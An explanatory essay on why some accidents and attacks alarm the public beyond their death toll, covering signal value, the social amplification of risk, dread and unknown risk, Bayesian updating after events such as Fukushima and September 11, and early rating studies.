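# Signal value: why some accidents and attacks alarm the public more than their death toll, and what AI incidents may signal

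## What it means for an event to be a signal

Research on risk perception studies how people judge dangers and why their judgements differ from those of engineers and statisticians. One of its older puzzles is why public alarm follows the death toll only loosely. The radiation released in 1979 at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, probably killed nobody, but the accident changed nuclear power around the world. Train wrecks that kill many people often change little outside the families of the dead. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of dangers that kill steadily but hardly alarm anyone.

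Some events alarm the public more than their death tolls would suggest, partly because people treat them as evidence about what will happen next. Signal value is how much an event makes people think that similar or worse events are more likely than they had believed. Older papers also call it "signal potential" or "informativeness". A train wreck has little signal value because people already know trains and roughly what goes wrong with them. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory can have a lot if people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the system. Researchers developed the idea by studying nuclear power, chemicals and waste, and the question of what an event signals now also arises for accidents and attacks that involve artificial intelligence.

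An event's direct harm is the deaths, injuries and damage that the event itself causes. Its ripple effects are the indirect consequences, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new regulation or damage to a whole industry. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of it because of bacterial contamination and ordered it burned. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, and the French lost sales even though the contaminated cheese was Swiss. Signal value is only one cause of ripple effects. A lawsuit, for example, can ruin a company without changing anyone's view of the risk of another accident.

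### Counting deaths

The idea grew out of a practical question in safety planning. Suppose one design will cause a single accident that kills 100 people, and another will cause 100 accidents that kill one person each. Should a planner be indifferent between them?

Several analysts had proposed to answer with a formula in which the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people is proportional to *N*^α, that is, *N* raised to the power alpha. Everything then depends on alpha:

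- If α = 1, the formula is risk-neutral. The single accident costs 100 units and the 100 small ones cost 100 units together.
- If α is greater than 1, it is risk-averse. With α = 2 the single accident costs 10,000 units, against 100 for the small ones.
- If α is less than 1, it is risk-prone. With α = 0.5 the single accident costs only 10 units, and the planner should prefer it.

A common view was that one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, so alpha should exceed 1. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) describes a contrary psychological finding, "psychophysical numbing," in which the death of one known person can move people more than the prospect of a very large loss of life, because feeling does not increase in proportion to the number of deaths. If social cost followed feeling, alpha would be below 1.

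Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) drew on empirical studies in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* to argue that no function of *N*, the number of deaths, is enough to model an accident's impact on society, because accidents are signals of future trouble. An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes people think later accidents are more likely and will be more serious.

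No choice of alpha solves this problem, because any function of *N* assigns the same cost to a train wreck and a reactor accident that killed the same number of people. If the function rises with *N*, it also assigns a higher cost to a train wreck with 50 deaths than to a reactor accident with two, though the public may well react more strongly to the reactor accident. For an accident with no deaths, *N*^α is zero. A planner could add a fixed cost for every accident, but it would be the same for a harmless derailment and for Three Mile Island.

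Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wanted to replace such formulas with models that detailed the significant events and consequences likely to follow an accident. This is much harder than counting deaths, because forecasting ripple effects requires some account of which accidents people will find ominous.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

That account came from studies in which people rated hazards on a list of qualities. In an early version, described by Slovic and Weber, participants rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales, including whether it was voluntary or involuntary, chronic or catastrophic, old or new, controllable or not, and known or unknown to science. Many of the ratings were correlated. For instance, hazards rated as voluntary also tended to be rated as controllable and well known. Researchers could therefore use factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many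 correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions.

The best-known result is a map of 81 hazards that Paul Slovic, a psychologist at Decision Research in Oregon, published in 1987 in the *Science* article *Perception of Risk*. Fifteen characteristics reduce to two main dimensions:

- **Dread risk** groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, with risks and benefits that fall on different people. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest.
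- **Unknown risk** groups hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. Chemical and DNA technologies score particularly high.

Several studies found a third dimension, the number of people exposed. Dread risk mattered most for attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

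When four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays higher than the League members did, at 7th rather than 22nd. Expert rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people who are asked to estimate annual deaths give figures somewhat like the technical ones, but their judgements of *risk* also depend on other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations.

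Slovic's 1987 article connected this map to signals. How informative an accident is seems to depend on where people already place the hazard. An accident with a hazard high in both dread risk and unknown risk should produce the largest ripple effects. Unknown risk may reflect how much people think there is still to find out, and dread risk how bad the finding could be. But the map records opinions of whole classes of hazard, so showing that the dimensions predict signal value requires separate studies in which people judge particular accidents.

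### The social amplification of risk

A year later, Slovic and seven other researchers made signal value part of the broader social amplification of risk framework. It describes how media, institutions and groups strengthen or weaken the public response to an event. Kasperson and colleagues explain the order of this process with a metaphor from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, changes it and sends it on.

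The process begins with a risk event, which can be an accident of any size, a routine release, a discovery of pollution or a report that people have been near something harmful.

Information about the event then spreads. Direct experience can alarm people (a tornado) or reassure them (years of driving without a crash). Most people learn of the event from the news or from each other, and four attributes of that information affect their response. A large volume of it can make a risk seem greater, even when the coverage is balanced, because it is easier to scare people than to "unscare" them. Open disputes among experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic presentation fixes an event in memory, as headlines of "Thousands Dead!" did after the reactor accident at Chernobyl. Words and images also carry associations, so a "dump" sounds worse than a disposal facility.

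In the framework, the people and institutions that pass information on are called amplification stations. They include scientists, risk managers, public agencies, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station lets through only some of the signals, interprets them, attaches values to them, checks the result against the views of its peers and decides what to do. Filtering can start early. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. From the outset, reporters and politicians heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

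The 1988 version predates social media. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) adds social platforms to the list of stations and reviews research on them. In one experiment, messages about a risk grew shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people. Another study found that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while weakening it for another.

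Public response is the next stage, and Kasperson and colleagues propose four mechanisms behind it. People use mental shortcuts and their own values to judge what they hear. Political and social groups take up the issue and harden their positions. A place or technology may acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it. The remaining mechanism is signal value, which the framework illustrates with events like these:

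| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| Scientists report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks |
| News media report that waste has spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute the validity of an epidemiological study | The experts do not understand the hazard |
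| Regulators describe a contaminant in drinking water as a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people at risk |

No event in the table is a fatal accident, and the last is an attempt to reassure. A formula that starts from the number of deaths therefore can't be applied to these events.

People's responses to an event have ripple effects. Sales and property values fall, insurance costs more, regulators tighten the rules, and other technologies may lose public acceptance. People notice these effects and respond to them, so the consequences can spread from the victims to the company, then to its industry, then to industries with similar problems. The responses may also change the danger itself. If a lorry with hazardous cargo crashed near a waste site, protesters might block the road, which could raise the chance of another crash.

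Attenuation is the same process with the opposite result, in which a serious hazard draws little public response. People need some attenuation because nobody could attend to every danger they meet in a day, but it can also do harm. One study in the 2022 review used the framework to examine the US opioid crisis. Before 2011, the warning signs were increasing but the public response stayed muted, which allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency.

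Critics have said that the framework can't be tested and is useful at most for describing cases afterwards. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues largely accept this description. They call it a framework, not a theory, and defend it as a way to organise evidence. The opioid study similarly found that it helped arrange historical information but couldn't settle whether society's response had been appropriate. The framework therefore suggests where to look, but the claim that signal value drives ripple effects needs other evidence.

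Another criticism, from Steve Rayner, is that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and everything after it as distortion. The 1988 paper explicitly denies that there is a "true" risk and a "distorted" one. But it opens with the puzzle of why the public reacts so strongly to events that experts consider minor, which uses the expert estimate as the baseline. Later researchers have tried to drop this baseline and instead study how groups come to hold views of a risk that other groups contest.

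The disagreement affects how much to spend on prevention. Slovic and Weber argue that it might be worth spending more to prevent high-signal events than a cost-benefit analysis of the direct harm would justify. Even mistaken fears can cause real losses, such as when customers leave a company, and an analysis that omits those losses understates the cost of the event. But if the fear is mistaken, giving the public better information might be cheaper than preventing the event.

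### Accidents and attacks

Nearly all of this concerns accidents, meaning harmful events that nobody intended, whether or not someone was negligent. An attack is a harmful event that a person or group caused on purpose. People learn from an accident mainly about a technology and those who manage it, while from an attack they learn mainly that an adversary wants to do this kind of harm, is able to, and may try again.

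*Terrorism as Hazard* (Slovic 2002), written after the September 11 attacks, called terrorism "a new species of trouble". Slovic and Weber explain the phrase by comparing three sources of disaster. Floods and earthquakes are "games against nature". Technological failures and human errors, as at Chernobyl or the Bhopal chemical plant, also happen by chance, and analysts can at least attach probabilities to them. Terrorism involves an intelligent and motivated opponent, so it belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Unlike a mechanical fault, an attacker can respond to precautions, for example by choosing a railway station when the airport is well guarded.

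The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to what an opponent who adapts will do next. Terrorist attacks originate in the terrorists' minds, and Slovic judged the available models of how terrorists think too crude to predict where, when and how they would next attack. In *Terrorism as Hazard*, Slovic discusses one alternative, vulnerability analysis, which looks for weak points an attacker could exploit and so depends less on knowing how likely an attack is. Slovic also asks analysts to build social amplification into their work.

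An attack may also alarm people for longer than an accident. After an accident, investigators can look for the cause and managers can fix it. After an attack, the attackers may still be at large or have imitators. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), an essay on decisions about terrorism, says that terrorism differs from other disasters in being intentional and malevolent, and also in having no natural end, so nobody can sound the "all clear". This is plausible, though some accidents have no clear end either. The sociologist Kai Erikson had already used the phrase "all clear" in writing about human-made disasters in his 1994 book *A New Species of Trouble*. He was thinking especially of toxic accidents. The American Scholar's *A Newer Species of Trouble* describes how people dread contamination after such accidents because they don't know where it is, and so fear it everywhere, including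 in their own bodies.

Slovic and Weber expected people to rate the September 11 attacks and the anthrax attacks that followed as extremely high on both dread risk and unknown risk, though they knew of no recent studies that had measured this. They used the idea of signals to explain why society responded so strongly. In their account, an attack anywhere can seem to warn of disaster everywhere, as one would expect if people are learning about an enemy who can move.

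The two kinds of event overlap somewhat. A successful attack also shows people something about the guards and the technology, and an accident can lead to an attack. Kasperson and colleagues imagine a mishap at a waste facility that gives an opponent or a disgruntled worker the idea of repeating it through sabotage.

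## How one event can change an estimate of risk

A strong public response to a small accident could be an error or a sound inference. A formula called Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much people should learn from one event.

*Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Zeckhauser, Kousky and Pratt, 2009) explains the rule for updating an estimate of risk. A person starts with a prior, a belief about how likely something is before any new evidence. The person then considers how plausible the new evidence would be if the risk were low, moderate, high, and so on. Combining the prior with these judgments gives the posterior, the updated belief. Roughly, an event makes a high estimate of the risk more credible if it would be much less surprising under a high risk than under a low one.

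### Accidents and unknown rates

For accidents, analysts often use a version called the gamma-Poisson rule. It assumes that accidents happen independently at a constant rate that is not known exactly (the Poisson part), and it describes the uncertainty about that rate with a family of curves called gamma distributions. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) explains that the analyst treats prior knowledge as if it were a record of *a* accidents in *b* years, so the expected rate is *a*/*b*. If *y* more accidents happen in the next *t* years, the expected rate becomes (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *t*).

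To use invented numbers, suppose that a familiar technology has had 1,000 accidents in 10 years, or 100 a year, and the next year brings 101. The new estimate is 1,101/11, or about 100.09 a year. The extra accident barely changes the estimate, even if it was terrible for the people in it.

Suppose a new technology has had no accidents. Analysts guess that it will have about one per century, but they aren't at all confident, so they give this guess only as much weight as a record of half an accident in 50 years, or 0.01 a year. Then an accident happens the next year. The new estimate is 1.5/51, or 0.029 a year, almost three times the old one. If the year had passed without an accident, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.5/51, or 0.0098. A year with an accident therefore changes the estimate far more than a year without one, even for someone who reasons perfectly.

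Using half an accident in a prior is a convention among professionals. *Constrained Noninformative Priors* (Atwood, 1994), a report for the US nuclear regulator, presents a prior for analysts who have a rough idea of an average rate and know nothing else. For this kind of data, the prior is equivalent to half a failure in a time of 1/(2 × the average rate). If the average rate is 0.01 a year, that time is 50 years.

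The rule also shows what makes an accident informative. If the new period is short compared with *b*, one accident multiplies the estimate by about 1 + 1/*a*:

| Accidents' worth of prior evidence (*a*) | Effect of one more accident on the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 times |
| 1 | about 2 times |
| 10 | up about 10% |
| 1,000 | up about 0.1% |

In this calculation, the change in the estimate depends on how much evidence people had before the event, which is close to unknown risk. The formula doesn't include the number of deaths or anything that corresponds to dread risk.

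### The case of Fukushima

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied the rule to the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. They counted ten core-melt accidents since 1955, including Fukushima as a single accident, in about 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Their prior was the upper bound from a 1975 American safety study, roughly one core melt in 3,500 reactor-years. On these assumptions, Fukushima raised the expected rate by only about 7%. The increase was small, as the table shows, because the prior and the nine earlier accidents together counted as ten accidents. One more added about a tenth, less a little for the extra year of operation.

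The 7% rise, which makes the worldwide alarm look excessive, assumes that the rate never changes and that one year's accidents are unrelated to the next year's. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque doubt both assumptions. Most of the core melts happened early in the history of nuclear power, and many of the same reactors run from one year to the next, so the counts in neighbouring years reflect the same technology and knowledge. When they let the rate follow a steady trend over time, Fukushima more than tripled it. When they used a model that gives recent years more weight than distant ones, the risk of a core melt in the following year rose tenfold. Their slides, *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, give a rise of about 44-fold for the same type of model.

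The analysts' answers for a single accident therefore range from 7% to 44-fold. Much of the difference comes from how relevant the accidents of the 1960s are to the reactors of 2011. The less relevant they are, the more Fukushima changes the estimate, because it becomes one of very few useful observations rather than one more accident in a long record. I would put little weight on the exact figures, but someone who treated Fukushima as important evidence about nuclear power wasn't necessarily reasoning badly.

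### How people actually update

Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs follow the rule at least loosely. *Dinner with Bayes* (Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2015) reports an online experiment in which participants estimated their risk of food poisoning before and after learning about the average consumer's eating habits. Most revised their estimates in line with Bayesian learning. *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* describes an experiment in which people could buy insurance against an uncertain loss over many rounds. Participants gave the outcomes they had experienced proportionate weight, without favouring the most recent ones. Neither experiment involved anything like a reactor accident, though.

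Zeckhauser and colleagues suspect that people do worse with extreme events, updating too little after a familiar risk and too much after a "virgin" risk, one that they had neither experienced nor thought about. For example, if a virgin risk should raise someone's estimate from 0.01% to 1%, the person might go to 5%. The researchers trace this overreaction partly to the special weight that people give to the step from zero to something, and partly to how easily a recent event comes to mind.

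Zeckhauser and colleagues take their evidence from Kousky's study of house prices in St. Louis County, Missouri, before and after the great flood of 1993. Prices fell by about 3% in areas where planners expected a flood only once in 500 years, whether or not the water had reached them. Prices hardly changed in areas with an expected flood every 100 years, many of which were under water in 1993. Zeckhauser and colleagues conclude that owners in these 100-year areas should have learned more from the flood than they did, even though they already knew about floods. Two centuries of records are too short to establish the rate of a once-in-a-century event, changes to the rivers were making floods more likely, and the 1993 flood was much worse than earlier ones.

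How people learn about a risk may also affect how they judge it. Slovic and Weber review experiments in which people gave rare events too much weight when they read a description of the possible outcomes, but too little when they learned from their own repeated choices. One reason for the underweighting is that a short run of choices often includes no rare event. This could help explain why people underreact to familiar dangers.

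Even careful analysts can overestimate a risk when they rely on the first event that attracts their attention. Suppose a chemical leak of 100 tons is the first that anyone has noticed in 20 years. If a leak of 30 tons would also have made the news, the record suggests that leaks large enough to be noticed happen about once in 20 years, and leaks of 100 tons or more must be rarer than that. An analyst who concludes that leaks of 100 tons or more happen once in 20 years has therefore overestimated the risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Inferences from alarming events*, found that this mistake can easily overstate a risk by a factor of three.

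### Attacks and hostile campaigns

After an attack, people want to know whether somebody is trying to do more harm, so the useful calculation estimates the chance of a hidden cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a hostile campaign is under way. During a campaign, the chance of an attack in any given month is 50%, and otherwise the chance of a similar event from some other source is 0.1%.

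Out of 100,000 such months, 1,000 would have a campaign, and a total of 500 events would occur in those months. Another 99 events would occur in the 99,000 months without a campaign. So 500 of the 599 events come from campaigns, and a person who sees one event should raise the probability of a campaign from 1% to about 83%. If a campaign would continue at the same pace, the chance of an event next month rises from 0.6% to about 42%. These figures don't depend on how many people the attack killed.

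The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the prior probability of a campaign were one in 10,000, a single event would raise it only to about 5%. If similar events happened in 5% of months without a campaign, the original 1% would rise only to about 9%. People learn most from an attack when they already thought a campaign was possible and little else could explain the attack.

Attacks also violate the assumption of independence more than reactor accidents do. A successful attack can make further attacks more likely, because the attackers learn what worked and may repeat it, and other people may copy them. A core melt in one plant changes what people know about the danger, but it doesn't by itself make another plant more likely to fail. Outsiders also don't know how many "trials" lie behind one successful attack because, as Zeckhauser and colleagues point out, they can't easily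 tell how many attacks the authorities have prevented.

The estimated risk can also fall faster after an attack than after an accident. In the illustration, the probability of a campaign takes about nine quiet months to fall back to 1%, but an arrest can lower it that far in a day. If the police catch everyone involved, the campaign is over, and the chance of another event returns to about 0.1% a month. A repair after an accident usually doesn't have this effect. Engineers can replace the valve that failed, but the accident also made people think that a poorly understood machine has more faults than they had believed, and replacing the valve gives them little information about the other faults.

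This contrast has limits. An arrest cancels the signal only if people believe that the attackers had no accomplices and will have no imitators. They may not believe this, because, as Cato Unbound's essay on terrorism points out, nobody can sound the "all clear". The essay also reports simulations in which fear rises quickly after an attack and falls slowly. A repair can also cancel the signal if investigators show that one fault caused the accident and then remove it everywhere.

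Some scholars think the argument that adversaries learn and repeat their attacks has misled governments. In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart answer critics who say it is foolish to compare terrorism with drowning in the bath, because bathtubs don't plot. Since September 11, Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States, while 431 people drowned in bathtubs in 2011. Mueller and Stewart call the 2001 attacks an aberration that people mistook for a sign of what was to come. They found that terrorists' methods changed little afterwards, except perhaps for the use of vehicles. Of 124 Islamist plots against the United States up to 2017, the authorities broke up 97. Mueller and Stewart judge most of those plotters inept and think that, left alone, they might have raised the yearly death toll to 12 or perhaps 18.

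Mueller and Stewart's argument is a reminder that years without an attack are also evidence about risk. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he had been right, the chance of no such explosion in the next 11 years would have been about 9%. None happened, so his estimate was probably much too high. But people in the autumn of 2001 didn't have the evidence of the years that followed. It could have been reasonable for them to raise their estimates of risk sharply, even if they needed to lower them again later. Mueller and Stewart's evidence is strongest against people who never lowered them.

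### Probability neglect

In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when people feel strong emotions, they tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. If this happens after an attack, the public's alarm doesn't reflect a new estimate of probability.

*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes several experiments that support this. In one, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people offered about 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

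In another experiment, Harvard law students said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The average answers were:

| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in risk made a fourfold difference in payment when the description was plain, but hardly any when it was vivid. Each group had only 13 to 20 students, so the exact figures mean little, though a similar test at the University of Chicago gave results in the same direction. Anger may have the same effect as fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite a study in which outrage about nuclear waste affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

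I think these findings are a serious problem for reading public alarm as a careful estimate of risk. They don't rule out signal value, though, because the experimenters told people the probabilities, and after a real accident people have to estimate them for themselves. Sunstein (2002) notes that earlier research on mental shortcuts mostly asked how people think about a risk when they don't know its probability. That is the situation in which an event can act as a signal. A person might sensibly raise their estimate after an event and then ignore it when deciding what to do.

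During the sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in October 2002, residents had good reason to expect more shootings, but the danger to any one driver was still tiny. Some people drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that these trips almost certainly increased the overall risk of death. Bayes' rule can justify a large increase in an estimate of risk, but the new estimate may still be low, and a precaution may not be worth taking.

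Emotion can help people respond to risk as well as mislead them. Slovic and Weber describe fear as an early warning that keeps prompting people to act until they have dealt with a danger. But they also say that people often take one protective step, feel better and stop, even when they need to take several.

### Is there a true level of risk?

Steve Rayner's objection to treating the experts' estimate as the correct one also matters in practice. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, cite another early critic, Arie Rip, who worried that risk managers would try to correct the public's view when the mistake might be in the expert assessment.

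Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compare an American nuclear industry estimate of one core melt per 50,000 reactor-years with a worldwide record of one per 1,450. The record includes early reactors and other countries' plants, so it doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but it does give some reason to doubt it.

Busby and Onggo propose that amplification is a judgement one group makes about another. They interviewed people including farmers, vets, virologists, officials, journalists, retired people and mothers of young children about outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect humans. Each group tended to trust its own view and to find reasons why others were exaggerating or playing down the risk. Busby and Onggo had expected lay people to correct their first impressions after hearing from experts, but found no evidence of this. After a bird flu outbreak at Holton in England in 2007, one group explained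 away the official reassurance as a conspiracy between industry and government.

They then built a computer simulation with two actors, a public and a risk manager, who each judge whether the other is distorting the risk. The processes in the original framework were enough to make the two actors' views of the risk diverge, and mutual suspicion widened the gap much further. In the more complex versions, some anxiety and economic loss remained indefinitely after the outbreak had ended. The simulation models what could happen and doesn't measure any real outbreak, but it shows that researchers can study ripple effects without relying on a "true" risk.

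Paul Slovic, one of the framework's creators, accepts much of the criticism. In *The Risk Game*, he says that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and that experts' figures also depend on judgement. For instance, American coal mines became much safer between 1950 and 1970 measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per employee. A government that needs coal could reasonably choose the first measure, and a union leader could reasonably choose the second.

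This objection applies less to signal value than to amplification, because signal value compares what people believed before an event with what they believe afterwards, and neither belief has to be correct. But the objection applies again if someone claims that the public learned *too much* from an event. Bayes' rule can be used to check whether a person's new belief fits the old one, but not to determine which belief the person should have started with. Experts may disagree about that, as the Fukushima estimates show.

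### The danger of a circular explanation

Signal value can easily become an empty explanation. If we say Three Mile Island caused a strong reaction because it had high signal value, and our only evidence of that signal value is the strong reaction, then no accident could ever count against the theory.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure beliefs about future events separately from the reaction those beliefs are supposed to explain. They could ask people how likely a similar or worse event is, ask again after an accident, and check whether the change predicts lost sales or demands for regulation. The first estimate has to come before the accident, because people remember their old beliefs badly. Zeckhauser and colleagues report a survey in which about 40% of law students said their estimate of their personal risk from terrorism had been higher before September 11 than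 it was at the time of the survey. Since few Americans had imagined an attack on that scale, many of the students were probably misremembering.

In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 973 Americans for the probability of several events in the next 12 months, including being hurt in a terrorist attack (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). Answers about terrorism depended on whether people were within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but answers about everyday risks such as violent crime did not. This suggests that the estimates reflected beliefs about terrorism in particular, not only general gloom. The survey was taken after the attacks, so it can't show how much those beliefs had changed.

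Researchers rarely have risk estimates from before an accident that nobody expected. An easier test is to describe invented accidents to people, who will have seen no public reaction to them. This is one reason researchers have measured signal value by asking people to rate single accidents.

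## Rating studies of single accidents

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff supported their argument against death-toll formulas with three studies. People rated accidents on scales in two of the studies and chose between safety rules in the other.

### Ten invented accidents

Twenty-one women rated ten invented accidents on seven-point scales. Among other things, they judged how much suffering and grief each accident would cause, how much worry it would cause, and how much effort should go into preventing another. The researchers had written the accidents to differ in signal value as well as in deaths. Two of them make a sharp contrast:

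| Accident | Deaths | Worry | Effort to prevent a recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorite strike | 4,000 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear reactor accident | 1 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The women found the reactor accident far more worrying than the meteorite, although the meteorite killed 4,000 times as many people. A formula based on death tolls would rank the two accidents the other way round. The reactor accident's average score for effort was 7.0, the top of the scale, which means that at least 20 of the 21 people gave it the maximum.

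Across the ten accidents, the women tended to expect more suffering and grief when the death toll was higher, but they didn't tend to worry more. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it makes it unlikely that the women had overlooked the death tolls or didn't care about them. They recognised the loss from the meteorite but saw little reason to worry about another one.

The women presumably treated the meteorite strike as a fluke, although a simple count of past cases might make it look very informative, since few people have heard of a meteorite killing thousands. One strike doesn't make another more likely or give anyone a reason to doubt what astronomers say about other meteorites. In terms of Bayes' rule, the women answered as if their estimate for meteorites already had a lot of evidence behind it, unlike their estimate for reactors.

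The sample of 21 women is small, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. Even if their ratings had varied as much as the averages allow, the difference in worry would be more than three times its standard error, the usual measure of how much a result varies by chance. The bigger problem is that the sample can't represent the public. People with more trust in nuclear engineers might have given quite different answers.

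The ratings may also reflect things other than signal value. Nobody could do much about a meteorite, so its low score for effort may only mean that prevention seemed hopeless. The reactor accident's high score for worry doesn't show that the accident changed anyone's beliefs. A woman who already thought reactors were very dangerous could have given it a 6 without learning anything from it.

The researchers wrote the accidents to make a point, so the study shows that worry *can* diverge from the death toll, but not how often it does in real life. A stricter test would keep the hazard and the number of deaths the same and change only what the accident reveals. For example, two reactor accidents could each kill one worker, one because of a fault engineers already knew about and the other for reasons they can't explain.

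### When an accident kills one or two people

Another study came closer to this by holding the death toll almost constant. Seventy-eight students considered 30 hazards and rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. The researchers then compared the average rating for each hazard with its position on the dimensions of dread risk and unknown risk. They used correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one measure falls as the other rises):

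| Measure | Correlation with signal value |
|---|---|
| Dread risk | 0.58 |
| Unknown risk | 0.71 |
| Dread risk and unknown risk combined | 0.92 |
| Overall seriousness | 0.94 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Dread risk therefore accounts for about 34% of the variation in signal value between hazards, and unknown risk for about 50%. These shares add up to 84%, and the square root of 0.84 is 0.92, which matches the combined figure. The sum matches this closely only when the two dimensions are unrelated, so dread risk and unknown risk seem to provide different information about these 30 hazards.

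We would expect the link with unknown risk from Bayes' rule. Dread risk may also matter because signal value covers *worse* accidents too, and when people think a hazard could be catastrophic, they see more potential for a worse accident.

The correlations are imprecise because each is based on only 30 points, one average per hazard, even though 78 students took part. If the hazards were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.78 for dread risk and from about 0.47 to 0.85 for unknown risk. These intervals overlap so much that the study can't establish that unknown risk matters more. Averaging also removes the disagreements between students, so the 0.92 describes differences between hazards and would overstate how well anyone could predict one student's answers.

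The correlation of 0.94 with seriousness is harder to interpret. It could mean that people find an accident serious *because* it warns of others, which is what Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff needed for their argument. It could also mean that the students answered both questions by rating how bad each hazard seemed overall. Averages from 78 people contain some noise, so even two wordings of the same question might not correlate much above 0.94.

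The ten-accident study gives some reason to prefer the more favourable reading. Its ratings of suffering and worry diverged when the choice of accidents made that possible, so at least some people can distinguish the harm an accident does from the future trouble it signals. But that study had a different group rate different things. The students' answers can't settle whether signal value makes an accident seem serious or means nearly the same thing as seriousness.

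### Saving lives or preventing a catastrophe

A simpler explanation for why people react so strongly to reactor accidents is that they may hate the thought of many people dying at once, and a small accident brings that thought to mind. If so, they should be willing to accept more deaths on average to make sure that a catastrophe never happens.

The researchers tested this by asking several hundred students to choose between two safety rules, one that would save more lives on average and one that would prevent a catastrophe. With invented numbers, the first rule might prevent 20 separate deaths every year, and the second might prevent one accident every ten years that would kill 100 people, an average of 10 deaths a year.

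More than 70% of the students preferred the rule that saved more lives on average. This is evidence against the risk-averse formulas, at least as a description of what these students wanted. When the researchers made the death toll uncertain, support for preventing the catastrophe rose from under 30% to about 43%.

The size of the accident wasn't enough to persuade most students, though quite a few were persuaded by doubt about its size. Someone who hears about a minor radiation leak may similarly doubt whether the experts know the worst that could happen.

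But some students may have changed their minds because they imagined a much higher death toll when told that nobody knew it. They would then have chosen the rule against catastrophe to save more lives, without caring any more than before about catastrophes as such. Whichever explanation is right, about 57% still preferred the other rule.

The experiment also provides little direct evidence about signals, because the students were choosing policies and had no accident to learn from. It is mainly useful for weakening the rival explanation, and it does that only for students with nothing at stake. People who live near a chemical plant might care more about avoiding a single disaster that could destroy their town.

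### Problems with the two dimensions

The combined correlation of 0.92 is useful for prediction only if dread risk and unknown risk are stable dimensions that researchers can measure for any hazard. Later researchers have tested this assumption much more than the signal ratings, with mixed results.

The largest test is the Basel Risk Norms, ratings of 1,004 risks collected for *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024). The risks include vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, and the nine rating scales were much like those in earlier work. As before, two dimensions accounted for most of the variation, almost 80%. But the first explained most of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth.

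The first dimension looked like dread risk. The second didn't correspond well to unknown risk, because ratings of how new a risk was and how well people knew it were related at least as strongly to the first. Hussain and colleagues suggest that dividing risk into dread and unknown may be too simple for such a large and varied list. If the two overlap, their contributions to signal value won't add up as they did for the 30 hazards, and it becomes harder to tell which one makes an accident ominous.

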